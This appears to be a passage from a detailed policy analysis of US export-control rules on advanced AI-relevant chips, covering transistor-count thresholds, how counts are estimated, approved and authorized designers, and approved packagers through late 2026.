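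The method overstates transistor counts because published densities usually describe compact logic cells packed edge to edge. A real die also needs input and output circuits, wide power lines, and larger cells where speed matters more than size. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for example, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or about 98 million per square millimeter. Its process belongs to a TSMC generation with a published density of around 140 million per square millimeter. Multiplying that density by the H100's area gives about 114 billion transistors, over 40% too many.

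TSMC's newer processes are denser, so the largest die that can pass by this method is getting smaller. The densities below are third-party estimates from the reference site WikiChip for the 7 and 3 nanometer processes, the analysis site Angstronomics for 5 nanometers, and TechInsights for 2 nanometers.

| TSMC process | Transistors per square millimeter | Largest die below 30 billion | Largest die below 40 billion |
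|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (N7) | 91 million | about 330 mm² | about 440 mm² |
| 5 nm (N5) | 138 million | about 217 mm² | about 290 mm² |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 216 million | about 139 mm² | about 185 mm² |
| 2 nm (N2) | 313 million | about 96 mm² | about 128 mm² |

The hypothetical phone processor from earlier, with a die of 110 square millimeters, counts as just under 24 billion transistors at the 3 nanometer density and passes. A die of the same size on the 2 nanometer process counts as more than 34 billion and fails, even if its true count is well below 30 billion. At 16 nanometers, the oldest node the rule covers, any single die passes. That process fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimeter, and standard lithography equipment cannot print a die larger than about 858 square millimeters, so the density method gives at most about 25 billion transistors.

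The definition leaves open whose density figure to use. WikiChip's early estimate for TSMC's 5 nanometer process was 171 million transistors per square millimeter, while Angstronomics later reported 138 million. A 200-square-millimeter die has 34 billion transistors by the first figure and under 28 billion by the second. The foundry has its own data and would presumably prefer a low number. But BIS defines density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" in a square millimeter, which seems to mean the maximum the process allows rather than the density of a typical design.

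The density method can also give too low a figure for a logic die with a lot of built-in memory, because such memory packs its transistors more tightly than ordinary logic does. The first AI processor from the US company Groq keeps its working data in a large on-chip memory and has 26.8 billion transistors on a 14 nanometer die of about 725 square millimeters. That is 37 million per square millimeter, while the usual figure for logic on processes of that generation is around 30 million. Multiplying the usual figure by the area gives about 22 billion, nearly a fifth too few. BIS's assurance that the true count will not exceed the limit holds for such a die only if the foundry's density figure reflects the higher density of the memory.

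### Counting from the layout file

For "edge cases", BIS allows the foundry or packager to estimate the transistor count from the GDS file, the layout file that describes the shapes in each layer of the chip. A transistor is formed where a gate crosses a strip of active silicon, so standard design verification software can count these crossings.

By the density method, a 320-square-millimeter die on the process with 100 million transistors per square millimeter has 32 billion transistors, which is over the 30 billion threshold. But if much of the die consists of analog circuits and external connections, the software may find only 24 billion transistors in the layout. The foundry can then use the lower figure to attest that the package is below 30 billion.

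The layout method needs the customer's design file, which a contract may prohibit the foundry from analyzing. The result also depends on what counts as one transistor. Designers often draw one large transistor as several smaller ones side by side, so a layout contains more transistors than the circuit diagram. Intel reported 995 million transistors in the diagram of its 2011 Sandy Bridge processor and 1.16 billion in the layout, about 17% more. At the same ratio, a chip advertised as having 27 billion transistors would have more than 31 billion in its layout. A foundry that relies on the number in a press release could therefore get the attestation wrong, even if the customer reported that number honestly.

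Another problem is "dummy" transistors, which do no computing. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chipmakers' trade group, explained in its comments on the rule that designers add them so that steps such as etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The association believed the rule did not specify whether they count, and asked BIS to exclude them explicitly.

BIS describes the layout method as an estimate of "both active and passive" transistors. It does not define either term, and engineers normally class every transistor as an active component. "Passive" most naturally refers here to transistors that never switch, which would include the dummies. On that reading, a die with 28 billion working transistors and 3 billion dummies exceeds the limit. The association has the better technical argument, because the limit is meant to indicate computing power, but a foundry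 close to the limit would be unwise to leave the dummies out unless BIS agrees.

Under the density method the question does not arise. The area of the die already includes whatever the designer put there.

### Several dies in one package

Designers increasingly build large processors from several smaller dies, partly because a defect then ruins less silicon. Under the rule, the transistors in all the dies count toward the limit. If one foundry makes a die with 18 billion transistors and another makes a die with 14 billion, each die is well below the limit, but a package containing both has 32 billion and exceeds it. Under Red Flag 19, each foundry could have left the other's die out of its calculation. Whoever attests to the count now needs the figures for both.

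Transistors are added up across all the dies in a package, but not across separate packages. Splitting a processor into two dies therefore doesn't lower the count if both end up in the same package. But a designer could put each die in its own package and mount the packages on one circuit board. A board with eight packages of 25 billion transistors each would have 200 billion transistors, with every package below the limit. According to 이, the November 2026 amendment targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split designs to stay below the limit and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan.

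Such a board would be less useful than a single large processor with the same number of transistors, since signals between packages are slower and use more energy than signals within one. This drawback may not be prohibitive, because developers already train large AI models on thousands of separate packages. The performance density test addresses this kind of substitution, but the transistor limit has no equivalent.

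### The limits and their dates

The limit depends on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory and on the year in which the company completes the export, reexport or transfer.

| Shipment completed in | With high-bandwidth memory | Without high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated, so 30 billion on a literal reading |
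| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like an oversight. BIS sets the higher limits at 35 billion transistors for shipments "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the rule raises the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion, returns it to 30 billion for 2028 and then raises it to 40 billion, for no obvious reason. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until the end of 2028, but the preamble has the same wording as the regulation, so it does not support that reading. A foundry could ship a 33-billion-transistor product on an attestation throughout 2027, but would have to ask BIS whether it could still do so in January 2028.

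The threshold depends on the date of shipment, not the date of the order. The same product would fail if shipped in December 2026 but pass if shipped a month later.

BIS does not explain the increases. Presumably they allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors with each generation, while the limit stays at 30 billion for packages with the memory that most AI accelerators use. If so, the increases may be too small. Apple's basic Mac processor went from 16 billion transistors in the M1 of late 2020 to 28 billion in the M4 of May 2024, or about 17% a year. The limit for packages without that memory rises by a third between 2026 and 2029, or about 10% a year.

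The November 2026 rule does not appear to change these numbers. BIS mentions no new transistor limit in its summary, and 이, writing after the rule's release, still gives 30 billion as the basic figure. However, designers in the countries on the November list, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, can no longer qualify on transistor count, however low it is.

The transistor count had reportedly been used mainly by small and medium-sized designers without approved status, so the change affects companies with few alternatives. For unlisted designers elsewhere, the count still matters when a chip goes to a place that requires a license. For example, if a German designer without approved status wants its dies packaged in Malaysia, the shipment needs a license unless an approved packager there can attest to a low enough count.

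### How well the count tracks AI performance

Entry 3A090.a does not mention transistors, so the limit works only to the extent that the number of transistors indicates a chip's TPP and performance density. The entry's thresholds show that the match is imperfect. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 just reaches the density threshold if its die measures 270 square millimeters. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, that die has 27 billion transistors, which is below the limit.

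On a 3 nanometer process, a die of that size would count as 58 billion transistors, well over the 30 billion limit. But a designer using that process could reach the same TPP on a much smaller die, and a higher performance density does not take a chip out of 3A090.a. Performance per transistor is a more useful measure. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 200 for every billion transistors. At that rate, a chip needs only 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, and one just under the 30 billion limit could have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 4,800 at which a chip is restricted regardless of its performance density. At the same rate, even the exemption the Semiconductor Industry Association requested, for chips under 10 billion transistors, would include chips with a TPP of nearly 2,000.

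These figures somewhat overstate what a small chip can do. Its connections to memory and other chips do not shrink in proportion to its arithmetic units, so they take up a larger share of the die.

The table below applies the original limit of 30 billion transistors to real chips, as if each chip's designer had no status under the rule and the count were the only evidence. The transistor counts come from the designers. The TPP figures are calculated from advertised peak speeds without sparsity, except the M3 Max figure, which is a rough estimate. The A17 Pro and M4 figures include only the neural processor, but adding the rest of the chip would not bring either close to 1,600.

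| Chip | Use | Transistors | Approximate TPP | Under 3A090.a? | Effect of the 30 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phone | 19 billion | 280 | No | Correctly cleared |
| Apple M4 | Tablet and PC | 28 billion | 300 | No | Correctly cleared |
| Apple M3 Max | PC | 92 billion | Below 1,000 | No | Wrongly caught |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 4070 | PC graphics | 35.8 billion | 1,860 | No, because it is not for data centers | Wrongly caught |
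| Tesla driving computer chip (2019) | Car | 6 billion | 590 | No | Correctly cleared |
| Groq's first AI processor | Data center AI | 26.8 billion | 6,000 | Yes | Missed |
| Google TPU v4 | Data center AI | 22 billion | 4,400 | Yes | Missed |
| Nvidia L4 | Data center AI | 35.8 billion | 1,940 | Yes | Correctly caught |
| Nvidia A100 | Data center AI | 54 billion | 5,000 | Yes | Correctly caught |
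| Nvidia H100 | Data center AI | 80 billion | 15,800 | Yes | Correctly caught |

The limit easily separates phone chips from Nvidia's large accelerators, but it is much worse at separating powerful PC chips from them. The M3 Max has more transistors than an H100, although many of them are in general-purpose cores, graphics and video circuits that contribute little to TPP. Some newer car chips also exceed the limit. The Chinese carmaker NIO says its NX9031 driving chip has more than 50 billion transistors.

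The two missed chips weaken BIS's claim that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Google used the TPU v4 to train large models, and Groq built a cloud service on its processor. Both chips devote much of the die to arithmetic units and the memory that feeds them, and have less general-purpose circuitry than a graphics processor. But they are exceptions among well-known data center accelerators. The danger is that a designer could submit a false datasheet for a similar chip, and the true transistor count would make the datasheet more believable.

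The TPU v4 also shows that the counting method can determine whether a chip passes. Google says the die is smaller than 600 square millimeters and made on a 7 nanometer process. If it is close to that size, the density method gives more than 50 billion transistors and the chip fails. Google's own count is 22 billion, so the chip passes under the layout method unless its layout contains a great many extra or dummy transistors. BIS offered the layout method so that harmless chips would not fail because of an overestimate, but here the overestimate would have caught a restricted chip. In practice this does not affect Google, because its parent, Alphabet, is an approved designer.

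No method of counting transistors can distinguish between products that use the same die. Nvidia builds both the L4 and the RTX 4070 on its AD104 die, but the L4, a data center product, falls under 3A090.a, and the RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card, does not. Nvidia likewise based the H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, on the same die as the H100 but cut its TPP to about 2,370. The H20 still has all of that die's transistors, including any that the finished product cannot use.

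The higher limits will help some of the ordinary chips that the rule now catches, but they will also let through more of the restricted ones. The L4 uses conventional graphics memory rather than high-bandwidth memory, so its limit in 2027 would be 35 billion transistors, which it would narrowly exceed with 35.8 billion. From 2029, when the limit rises to 40 billion, a similar chip from an unlisted designer would pass on a layout count.

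## Approved and authorized chip designers

A foundry does not need a transistor count if an approved or authorized designer attests, under paragraph a of Note 1, that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density put it outside 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the approved designers by name. A designer becomes authorized without a decision by BIS if its headquarters is in an eligible location and it agrees to provide information. After December 31, 2026, it must also have applied to join the list of approved designers.

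### The attestation

BIS prescribes no form for the attestation. A published datasheet is enough, and a designer that publishes no performance figures could presumably put the two numbers in a letter. The transistor count doesn't matter, so Apple, an approved designer, can clear the M3 Max this way even though the chip is far over the transistor limit. Paragraph a depends on who designed the chip, not on who receives it, although WilmerHale describes this route as one for exports *to* a trusted designer. TSMC could therefore send Apple's dies to a packager that BIS has never vetted.

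Paragraph a is a poor fit for powerful chips that are not meant for data centers. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070 would fall under 3A090.a on its performance figures alone, and only Note 2 excludes it. Paragraph a mentions an attestation of the two figures but not the chip's purpose. A foundry could argue that a datasheet for a gaming card still indicates that the chip is outside the entry. The stricter reading, under which the datasheet would not be enough, makes some sense here because Nvidia uses the same die in the L4, a data center product. The choice of reading matters little to Nvidia, because an approved designer's dies can usually go to a packager under License Exception ACM if they need a license at all.

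It is harder to determine who counts as the designer, because BIS added definitions of "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT" to the EAR but did not define "designer". Design-service companies such as Taiwan's Alchip and Global Unichip turn a client's circuit description into a layout and order the wafers. If the service company is the designer, a client that is neither approved nor authorized could in effect rely on the service company's status. BIS wanted attestations from companies that are unlikely to misstate a chip's performance, which suggests that the client's status should matter, since the client decides what the chip is for. A cautious foundry would want both companies to be approved or authorized.

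### The original list

The January 2025 list, in supplement no. 6 to part 740, has 33 companies. BIS listed them alphabetically; the table below groups them by main business, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Type of company | Approved designers |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators and other data center chips | AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, Intel, Marvell, Nvidia |
| Cloud and internet services | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft |
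| Defense and aerospace | BAE Systems, Inc., Boeing, Honeywell, L3Harris, Raytheon |
| Phones, computers and consumer electronics | Apple, MediaTek, Qualcomm, Realtek, Sony |
| Cars and industrial equipment | Analog Devices, Infineon, NXP, Tesla, Texas Instruments |
| Servers and networks | Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Nokia |
| Memory and storage | Micron, Western Digital |
| Other | Block, Mitsubishi Group |

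Twenty-six of the 33 approved designers have their headquarters in the United States, counting BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British defense company. The rest are Infineon, NXP and Nokia in Europe, Sony and Mitsubishi in Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek in Taiwan. None is South Korean. Samsung is not an approved designer, although it designs its own phone processors and BIS accepts the transistor counts it provides as a packager. The most surprising name is probably Block, a payments company that also designs chips for mining bitcoin.

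BIS does not explain whether an entry covers a company's affiliates. Some entries would be useless if they covered only the named company. For example, Alphabet designs its AI chips through Google, and Mitsubishi Group is a family of separate companies with no common parent. Western Digital spun off its flash memory business as Sandisk in February 2025, a month after BIS published the list, and Sandisk presumably cannot rely on its former parent's entry.

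BIS gave no reasons for individual choices. It named the factors that the agencies on the End-User Review Committee had considered. (This committee, on which the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit, also decides who goes on the Entity List.) They looked at

- whether the company had a record of appropriate end uses,
- its licensing history, and any derogatory information, such as questions about who owns it,
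- whether it had long bought advanced chips, and the volume and nature of its trade in them,
- whether it could guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources, and
- where it had its headquarters and main operations.

A new company cannot show the long purchasing history that Qualcomm easily can. Cerebras was the only AI chip start-up on the list of approved designers.

The list seems to have changed little, if at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*, as of June 17, 2025, has the same names in the same order from Advanced Micro Devices to Meta. The April 2026 rule did not change the list, and BIS mentions no additions or removals in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

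### Applying for approval

Any company can ask to join the list unless it or its ultimate parent has headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS reasoned that designers from those places might come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. An Israeli, Malaysian or Brazilian designer can apply, for example. So can a company that has not designed a chip yet but has credible plans to.

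In the preamble, BIS describes applicants as designers that plan to produce at least one 3A090.a chip. Section 748.16 of the EAR, which governs applications, contains no such condition and must be the better guide. The preamble's condition would exclude companies that design only ordinary phone and car chips, even though these are the chips that paragraph a can clear. No matter who signs it, a datasheet cannot overcome the presumption for a chip that actually meets 3A090.a.

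The applicant emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion, with the information listed in supplement no. 4 to part 748. It must give

- every name it does business under and the physical address of every location,
- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate relationship with a government or military,
- the advanced-node logic chips that it expects to design, with their uses, performance and exact control list classifications,
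- a description of how it will keep the required records, and
- a certification, signed by someone with authority to bind the company, that it will comply with section 748.16.

These requirements still stood in August 2026, according to the reprint in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*.

The applicant must also sign a statement acknowledging that diverting the chips in violation of the EAR is illegal, promising to keep records, and agreeing to let US officials carry out on-site reviews. BIS sets no limit on how often officials may come, how much notice they must give or which sites they may see. Agreeing to these reviews may be the hardest part of the application for a foreign company whose most valuable asset is its unreleased designs. The acknowledgment is also oddly worded, because the applicant must affirm that chips "to be produced" by the foundry "have been exported" in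 accordance with the EAR, which nobody can yet know.

The original 33 approved designers could not have gone through this process, because BIS created it in the same rule that listed them. BIS promised "supplemental outreach" to ensure their continued compliance, but the rule does not require them to sign the statement later. The newest and smallest designers may therefore have agreed to on-site reviews that Nvidia has not agreed to, at least under this rule.

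The End-User Review Committee decides on each request. It follows the procedure for validated end-users, which are foreign companies that BIS has cleared in advance to receive certain US goods. BIS said in the preamble that the committee would judge new applicants by the same factors as the original companies, but the factors in section 748.16 omit the history of chip purchases. They add whether officials need to visit before approval, whether the applicant can meet the duties of a listed company, and what relationships it has with US and foreign companies. The committee also considers the home country's export controls and support for multilateral control regimes, so a government's policies can count against a designer with a clean record. The factors have no assigned weights, and the committee may consider others.

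A refusal does not create a new license requirement. The company remains eligible for BIS licenses and can apply again. BIS included these assurances so that companies would not be afraid to apply.

Approval does not expire, but BIS can suspend or revoke it, in whole or in part. The information in the application counts as a continuing representation, so the designer must promptly report any material change, even while the application is pending. A listed company must file a modification request if its name or control changes. The committee reviews a change of ownership against all the original criteria, so an approved designer could lose its status if it is sold. A listed company that can no longer comply must ask BIS to remove it from the list.

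### Authorized designers

In January 2025, thousands of chip designers were not on the list, and BIS did not want all of them to apply at once. It therefore accepted attestations from any designer that met three conditions. The designer had to

- have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5,
- not be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent with headquarters there, and
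- agree to give the foundry certain information, including what the foundry needs for a vetting form, which the foundry then reports to BIS.

A designer that meets these conditions has the status automatically, and its datasheet then counts the same as Nvidia's under paragraph a. BIS sees the foundry's reports only after the foundry has started supplying the designer, so the foundry initially does the vetting that the committee does for approved designers.

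BIS justified this trust by where the companies are headquartered. It said that the eligible places belong to multilateral export control regimes, have the legal power to control important items, or have some other incentive to ensure compliance. It wrote that companies there "will generally have a lower likelihood" of misrepresenting their chips. That is plausible as a generalization, but it is also the weakest point of the authorized category, because a company can choose where to register its headquarters. The condition about the ultimate parent is meant to catch Chinese-owned companies that register in one of these places, but it works only if the foundry can identify that parent.

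The words "located in" could disqualify honest companies. Many Taiwanese designers have engineering offices in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and read literally, the words might cover any company with such an office in a D:5 country. BIS more likely meant the legal entity that designs the chip and deals with the foundry. If so, a Taiwanese company with a sales office in Shanghai qualifies, but a Shanghai subsidiary that designs its own chips does not, even if its parent is Taiwanese.

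### The countries left out

Group A:1 is based on membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries, and includes the United States. Group A:5 is a list of close partners and overlaps heavily with A:1. The two groups include Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom and nearly all of the European Union, and together they cover most of the world's chip design outside China and Taiwan. India, where many foreign chip companies have large design centers, is in A:5.

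The two most important omissions apart from China are Israel and Singapore. Both are in A:6, another group of partners, but membership in that group does not count toward authorized status. Taiwan is also in A:6, but BIS singled it out for inclusion.

Much of Israel's chip design takes place inside American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Apple, which are on the approved list. The omission therefore mainly affects independent companies such as Hailo, which designs AI processors for cameras and cars. Singapore has fewer designers, but Bitdeer, a bitcoin-mining company headquartered there, designs its own mining chips, as Block does in the United States. Malaysia and Vietnam, which both want to expand chip design, are in neither A:1 nor A:5.

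These omissions have mattered more since November 2026, when, as 이 reports, designers in the D groups and the five countries named in the new rule could no longer fall back on the transistor count. A designer headquartered in Singapore cannot be authorized, so unless it is on the approved list, its foundry now needs a license for any shipment subject to the license requirement. Israel's position is less clear because it is in both D:4 and A:6, and BIS's earlier chip controls for the D groups exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6. If BIS kept that exception in the new provision, Israeli designers can still use the transistor count.

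The November rule's ownership test differs from the one for authorized status. A German designer with a Singaporean parent can no longer use the transistor count, because the parent is in one of the five named countries. But only a parent in Macau or a D:5 country rules out authorized status, so the German company can still use its datasheet.

### The cutoff at the end of 2026

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Under the January 2025 text, until April 13, 2026, a designer needed only to meet the three conditions. After that date, it also had to have applied for approved status, and it would lose authorized status 180 days after applying. A designer that applied on April 13 would have kept authorized status until October 10, 2026.

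The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) took effect on April 7, six days before the cutoff, and moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told S&P Global that designers from allied countries could stay authorized without worrying that their status would run out in 180 days, though this holds only until the end of December.

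The rule's summary and its operative text differ on whether December 31, 2026 is an application deadline. The operative text only replaces "April 13, 2026" with "December 31, 2026" in Note 1, so the 180 days still run from the day a designer submits its application, and there is no last day for applying. In the summary and the section on dates, however, BIS treats December 31 as a deadline by which it must receive applications, "after which time" applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. S&P Global also reported the date as an application deadline.

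Both versions give the same result for a designer that applies on the last day, because 180 days after December 31, 2026 is June 29, 2027. For other designers, the results can differ by months. The table applies to designers that meet the other conditions and that BIS has not approved in the meantime.

| Application submitted | Authorized status under the operative text | Authorized status under the summary |
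|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Ends with the cutoff, because the 180 days ran out on November 28, 2026 | Until June 29, 2027 |
| October 1, 2026 | Until March 30, 2027 | Until June 29, 2027 |
| December 31, 2026 | Until June 29, 2027 | Until June 29, 2027 |
| March 1, 2027 | None in January and February, then until August 28, 2027 | None after the cutoff |
| Never | Ends with the cutoff | Ends with the cutoff |

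The operative text is the law, and it puts designers who apply early at a disadvantage. Anyone who applied by July 4, 2026 will have used up the 180 days by the December 31 cutoff, however long BIS takes to decide, while a competitor that waited until December 31 will still have 180 days left. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, and the summary at the top of the rule, which starts everyone's 180 days at the cutoff, is fairer to early applicants. But the summary cannot override the regulation, and a foundry that relied on it would be taking a risk.

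Note 1 also does not cover December 31 itself, because one test applies "prior to" that date and the other "after" it. Officials are very unlikely to read this as suspending every authorized designer's status for a day, but a foundry with a large shipment could avoid the question by sending it on December 30.

It is unclear whether a designer can renew its authorized status by applying again. Section 748.16 allows a new application after a refusal, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff reads the rule as requiring an application "within the past 180 days". On that reading, a new application would restart the 180-day period, and a company could stay authorized indefinitely by reapplying. However, Note 1 refers to the submission of "its application", in the singular, which fits better with one period per company. The purpose of the limit also supports a single period, since BIS wanted approval to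 become the main way of qualifying. A refusal on day 60, for example, does not shorten the period, because nothing in Note 1 ends authorized status when the committee turns a designer down, though a foundry that learned of the refusal would have good reason to ask why.

The 180 days may not be enough time to review an application. BIS had 15 months before the first cutoff and still asked for more time, and section 748.16 does not itself set a deadline for the committee. A designer whose application is still pending on day 181 loses its status through no fault of its own. The loss would matter less now than in 2025 because BIS has since dropped the worldwide license requirement. But a Taiwanese designer that uses a packager in Malaysia would still lose License Exception ACM for any 3A090.a chips and have to rely on the transistor count for its other chips.

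BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention the cutoff, and Morrison Foerster still distinguishes between designers that are "approved" or "authorized" and those that are neither. With less than a month to go, an authorized designer that has not yet applied should plan for a December 31 cutoff.

### How many have applied

BIS does not appear to have published the number of applications or approvals. The only figures are forecasts in the paperwork estimates of the April 2026 rule, where BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more advisory opinion requests and 20 more approved designers. These forecasts can't be used to calculate an approval rate, because packagers and listed companies that want to change their entries use the same kind of request. They suggest that BIS expected the list to grow by more than half. BIS also estimated 38 hours of work for the 75 requests, or about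 half an hour each, which is hard to believe for an application that must cover a company's ownership, its military connections and the performance of every advanced chip it plans to design.

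## Packaging by the foundry or by an approved packager

A chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized can still qualify on its transistor count, but under Note 1 the count must come from the company that packages the chip. Paragraph b covers a foundry that packages its own die at a location outside Macau and Country Group D:5. Paragraph c covers an approved packager, which is a company named in supplement no. 7 to part 740. Until November 2026, both paragraphs applied to chips from any designer, including Chinese designers.

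### Why BIS trusts whoever closes the package

After a die leaves a foundry, it can be packaged with other dies or high-bandwidth memory. Only the company that does the packaging sees how many dies the package contains and whether it includes high-bandwidth memory. In the preamble to the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a foundry that does its own packaging will "know definitively" whether the finished part exceeds the limit, so it does not have to rely on the customer alone.

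For this reason paragraph b requires no vetting of the foundry. It also depends on where the packaging takes place, not where the foundry is headquartered, so its wording would let even a Chinese foundry use it for packaging done in Malaysia. BIS was probably thinking of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which make nearly all the advanced-node logic chips produced outside China.

An outside packager can count the dies and measure them, but it has to ask the foundry how densely the foundry's process packs transistors. The foundry in turn relies on the packager's transistor total. Although the two companies rely on each other, each supplies the fact it knows. The larger worry is that a packager could lose an order by telling the truth. BIS therefore decided to accept attestations only from packagers that US agencies have vetted, which it credits with "enhanced credibility".

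Paragraph c of the regulation requires an attestation that the transistor count is below the limit, so a package with 50 billion transistors fails even if Amkor assembles it. In one passage of the preamble, BIS writes that "processing" by an approved packager overcomes the presumption, without mentioning transistors, but the regulation does not support this.

Paragraph c also lacks paragraph b's location condition. Read literally, the January 2025 text let a foundry send low-count dies to Amkor's plant in Shanghai on Amkor's attestation, although the foundry could not have vouched for dies it packaged itself in the same city. Intel could have vouched for its own packaging at its Chengdu plant by attesting as an approved packager under paragraph c. BIS chose the listed companies partly by where they are headquartered and may have considered that enough, but it did not explain the difference.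 Dies are presumably easier to divert from a plant in China, wherever its owner is based, so a cautious foundry would not rely on this gap.

### From wafer to finished part

Suppose a German company designs a network processor with two dies. The company has no status under the rule because it has not agreed to give its foundry the information required of authorized designers. A foundry in Taiwan makes the main die, another foundry makes a small input/output die, and an ASE plant in Malaysia will package them. BIS prescribes no procedure for this, but the process would have to go roughly as follows.

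1. The foundry in Taiwan finds that the designer is neither approved nor authorized, so the datasheet cannot overcome the presumption. It asks the designer who will package the die.
2. The foundry calculates its own die's count. At 138 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 150 square millimeters counts as 20.7 billion, and the foundry passes this figure to ASE.
3. ASE has the assembly drawing, which shows every component in the package. It obtains a count of 1.8 billion for the small die from the company that made it, and arrives at a total of 22.5 billion.
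4. ASE attests to the foundry that the finished package will have fewer than 30 billion transistors.
5. The foundry ships the wafers to Malaysia without a license.
6. ASE cuts up the wafers, packages and tests the processors, and ships them to the designer or its customers. The presumption applies to ASE as well, and its own attestation overcomes it.

The wafers usually do not return to the foundry, which receives only the attestation and must have it before the wafers leave. In some orders, the foundry hires the packager itself and takes back the finished chips for delivery. It then needs the attestation twice, to send out the wafers and to deliver the chips.

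Paragraph c concerns the transistor count of "the final packaged IC", which does not exist when the foundry ships. The paragraph can therefore help a foundry only if the rule allows an attestation about a planned package. BIS must have intended to allow this, since it expected the rule to apply mainly when foundries ship to designers and packagers.

If the German company asked ASE to put two of the main dies in each package after the foundry's wafers had reached Malaysia, the count would rise to 43.2 billion and ASE could no longer make the attestation. Note 1 does not address the foundry's position in that case, so a foundry would be wise to require the packager, by contract, to report any change to the package design.

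It is also unclear whether one attestation covers a product for its whole life or each shipment needs its own. One per product seems enough as long as the package and the limit stay the same.

### The 24 approved packagers

BIS started with packagers that were already working on advanced-node logic chips and were outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS and the other export control agencies then vetted each one individually, using public sources and other information available to the government. The table groups the 24 companies on the January 2025 list by headquarters, except Fabrinet, which is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its main factories in Thailand.

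| Country | Foundries and other chip companies | Packaging and testing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, UMC | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd |
| South Korea | Samsung | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| United States | GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel | Amkor, QP Technologies |
| Japan | None | Shinko Electric |
| Malaysia | None | KESM |
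| Thailand | None | Fabrinet |
| Brazil | None | HT Micron |

Of the approved packagers, only Intel and IBM are also approved designers. Paragraph b lets a foundry vouch for dies it packages itself. Listing foundries such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel, UMC and GlobalFoundries as approved packagers also lets other companies rely on their packaging. If TSMC packages a die that GlobalFoundries made, GlobalFoundries needs an acceptable attestation before it ships the die to TSMC. GlobalFoundries cannot use paragraph b because it is not doing the packaging, but TSMC can attest under paragraph c.

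Several companies on the list, including Ardentec, Doosan Tesna and KESM, mainly test chips. Their listing is puzzling because paragraph c applies to a chip that an approved company *packages*. A company that only tests wafers does not assemble the finished part, so it cannot easily know what the part contains. The preamble uses the looser word "processing", which would cover testing, and BIS may have had that meaning in mind when it drew up the list.

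As with the designers, BIS does not explain whether an entry covers affiliates. The entry for ASE names the parent company, ASE Technology Holding, but its subsidiaries do the packaging, so the entry makes sense only if it covers them. The list includes HT Micron, a Brazilian company, but not its South Korean parent, the packager Hana Micron, and nothing suggests that a subsidiary's listing extends to its parent.

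The largest packagers not on the approved list are JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Tianshui Huatian. They are ineligible because they are headquartered in China, which also rules out JCET's plants in Singapore and South Korea. A joint venture majority-owned by Tongfu packages AMD processors in Penang, Malaysia. Because AMD is an approved designer, the venture's absence from the list does not matter for chips below the 3A090.a limits.

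Some large Taiwanese companies are missing too, including King Yuan Electronics, which tests chips for Nvidia, and ChipMOS and Chipbond, which specialize in memory and display chips. BIS did not explain individual omissions. These companies can apply under the same procedure as designers.

The list does not appear to have grown. In November 2026, 이 reported in ETNews that there were still 24 approved packagers, including the same six Korean companies.

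### Unlisted packagers and second packages

If a die goes to an unlisted packager and its designer has no status, nobody can give an attestation that Note 1 accepts, so the die is still presumed to be a 3A090.a chip even if it has only 5 billion transistors. The same presumption applies when the unlisted packager ships the finished chips. The rule therefore gave unlisted designers a strong incentive to move their packaging to listed companies.

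The same problem arises if a designer wants to take delivery of bare wafers and choose a packager later, because until then there is no final package to attest to. Designers do this to keep stock that they can finish quickly when orders arrive.

Packaging often involves more than one company. In TSMC's CoWoS process, used for large AI accelerators, the processor dies and memory first go onto a shared layer of silicon or similar material. The assembly then goes onto the base that connects it to a circuit board, and TSMC has outsourced part of this last step to companies such as ASE. TSMC and ASE are both on the list, so they can split the work without difficulty. If an unlisted company did the last step, TSMC would know about every die already in the assembly but could not be sure that nobody would add another. The words "final packaged IC" suggest that an approved company has to complete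 the package.

A finished package can also go into a second, larger one. Phone manufacturers commonly mount a memory package on top of the processor, which is harmless under the rule because memory does not count. But a second packager could combine two packages of 25 billion transistors each into a module with 50 billion. The first packager's attestation would then be accurate for its own packages but not for the module, and Red Flag 19 had much the same weakness.

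Note 1 does not specify how far along the chain an attestation must extend. A packager that knows about the second step should count everything in the final part and find out who will assemble it. If it does not know about that step, it can attest only to the package it was hired to make, which weakens the protection against a dishonest customer.

### What changed on November 19, 2026

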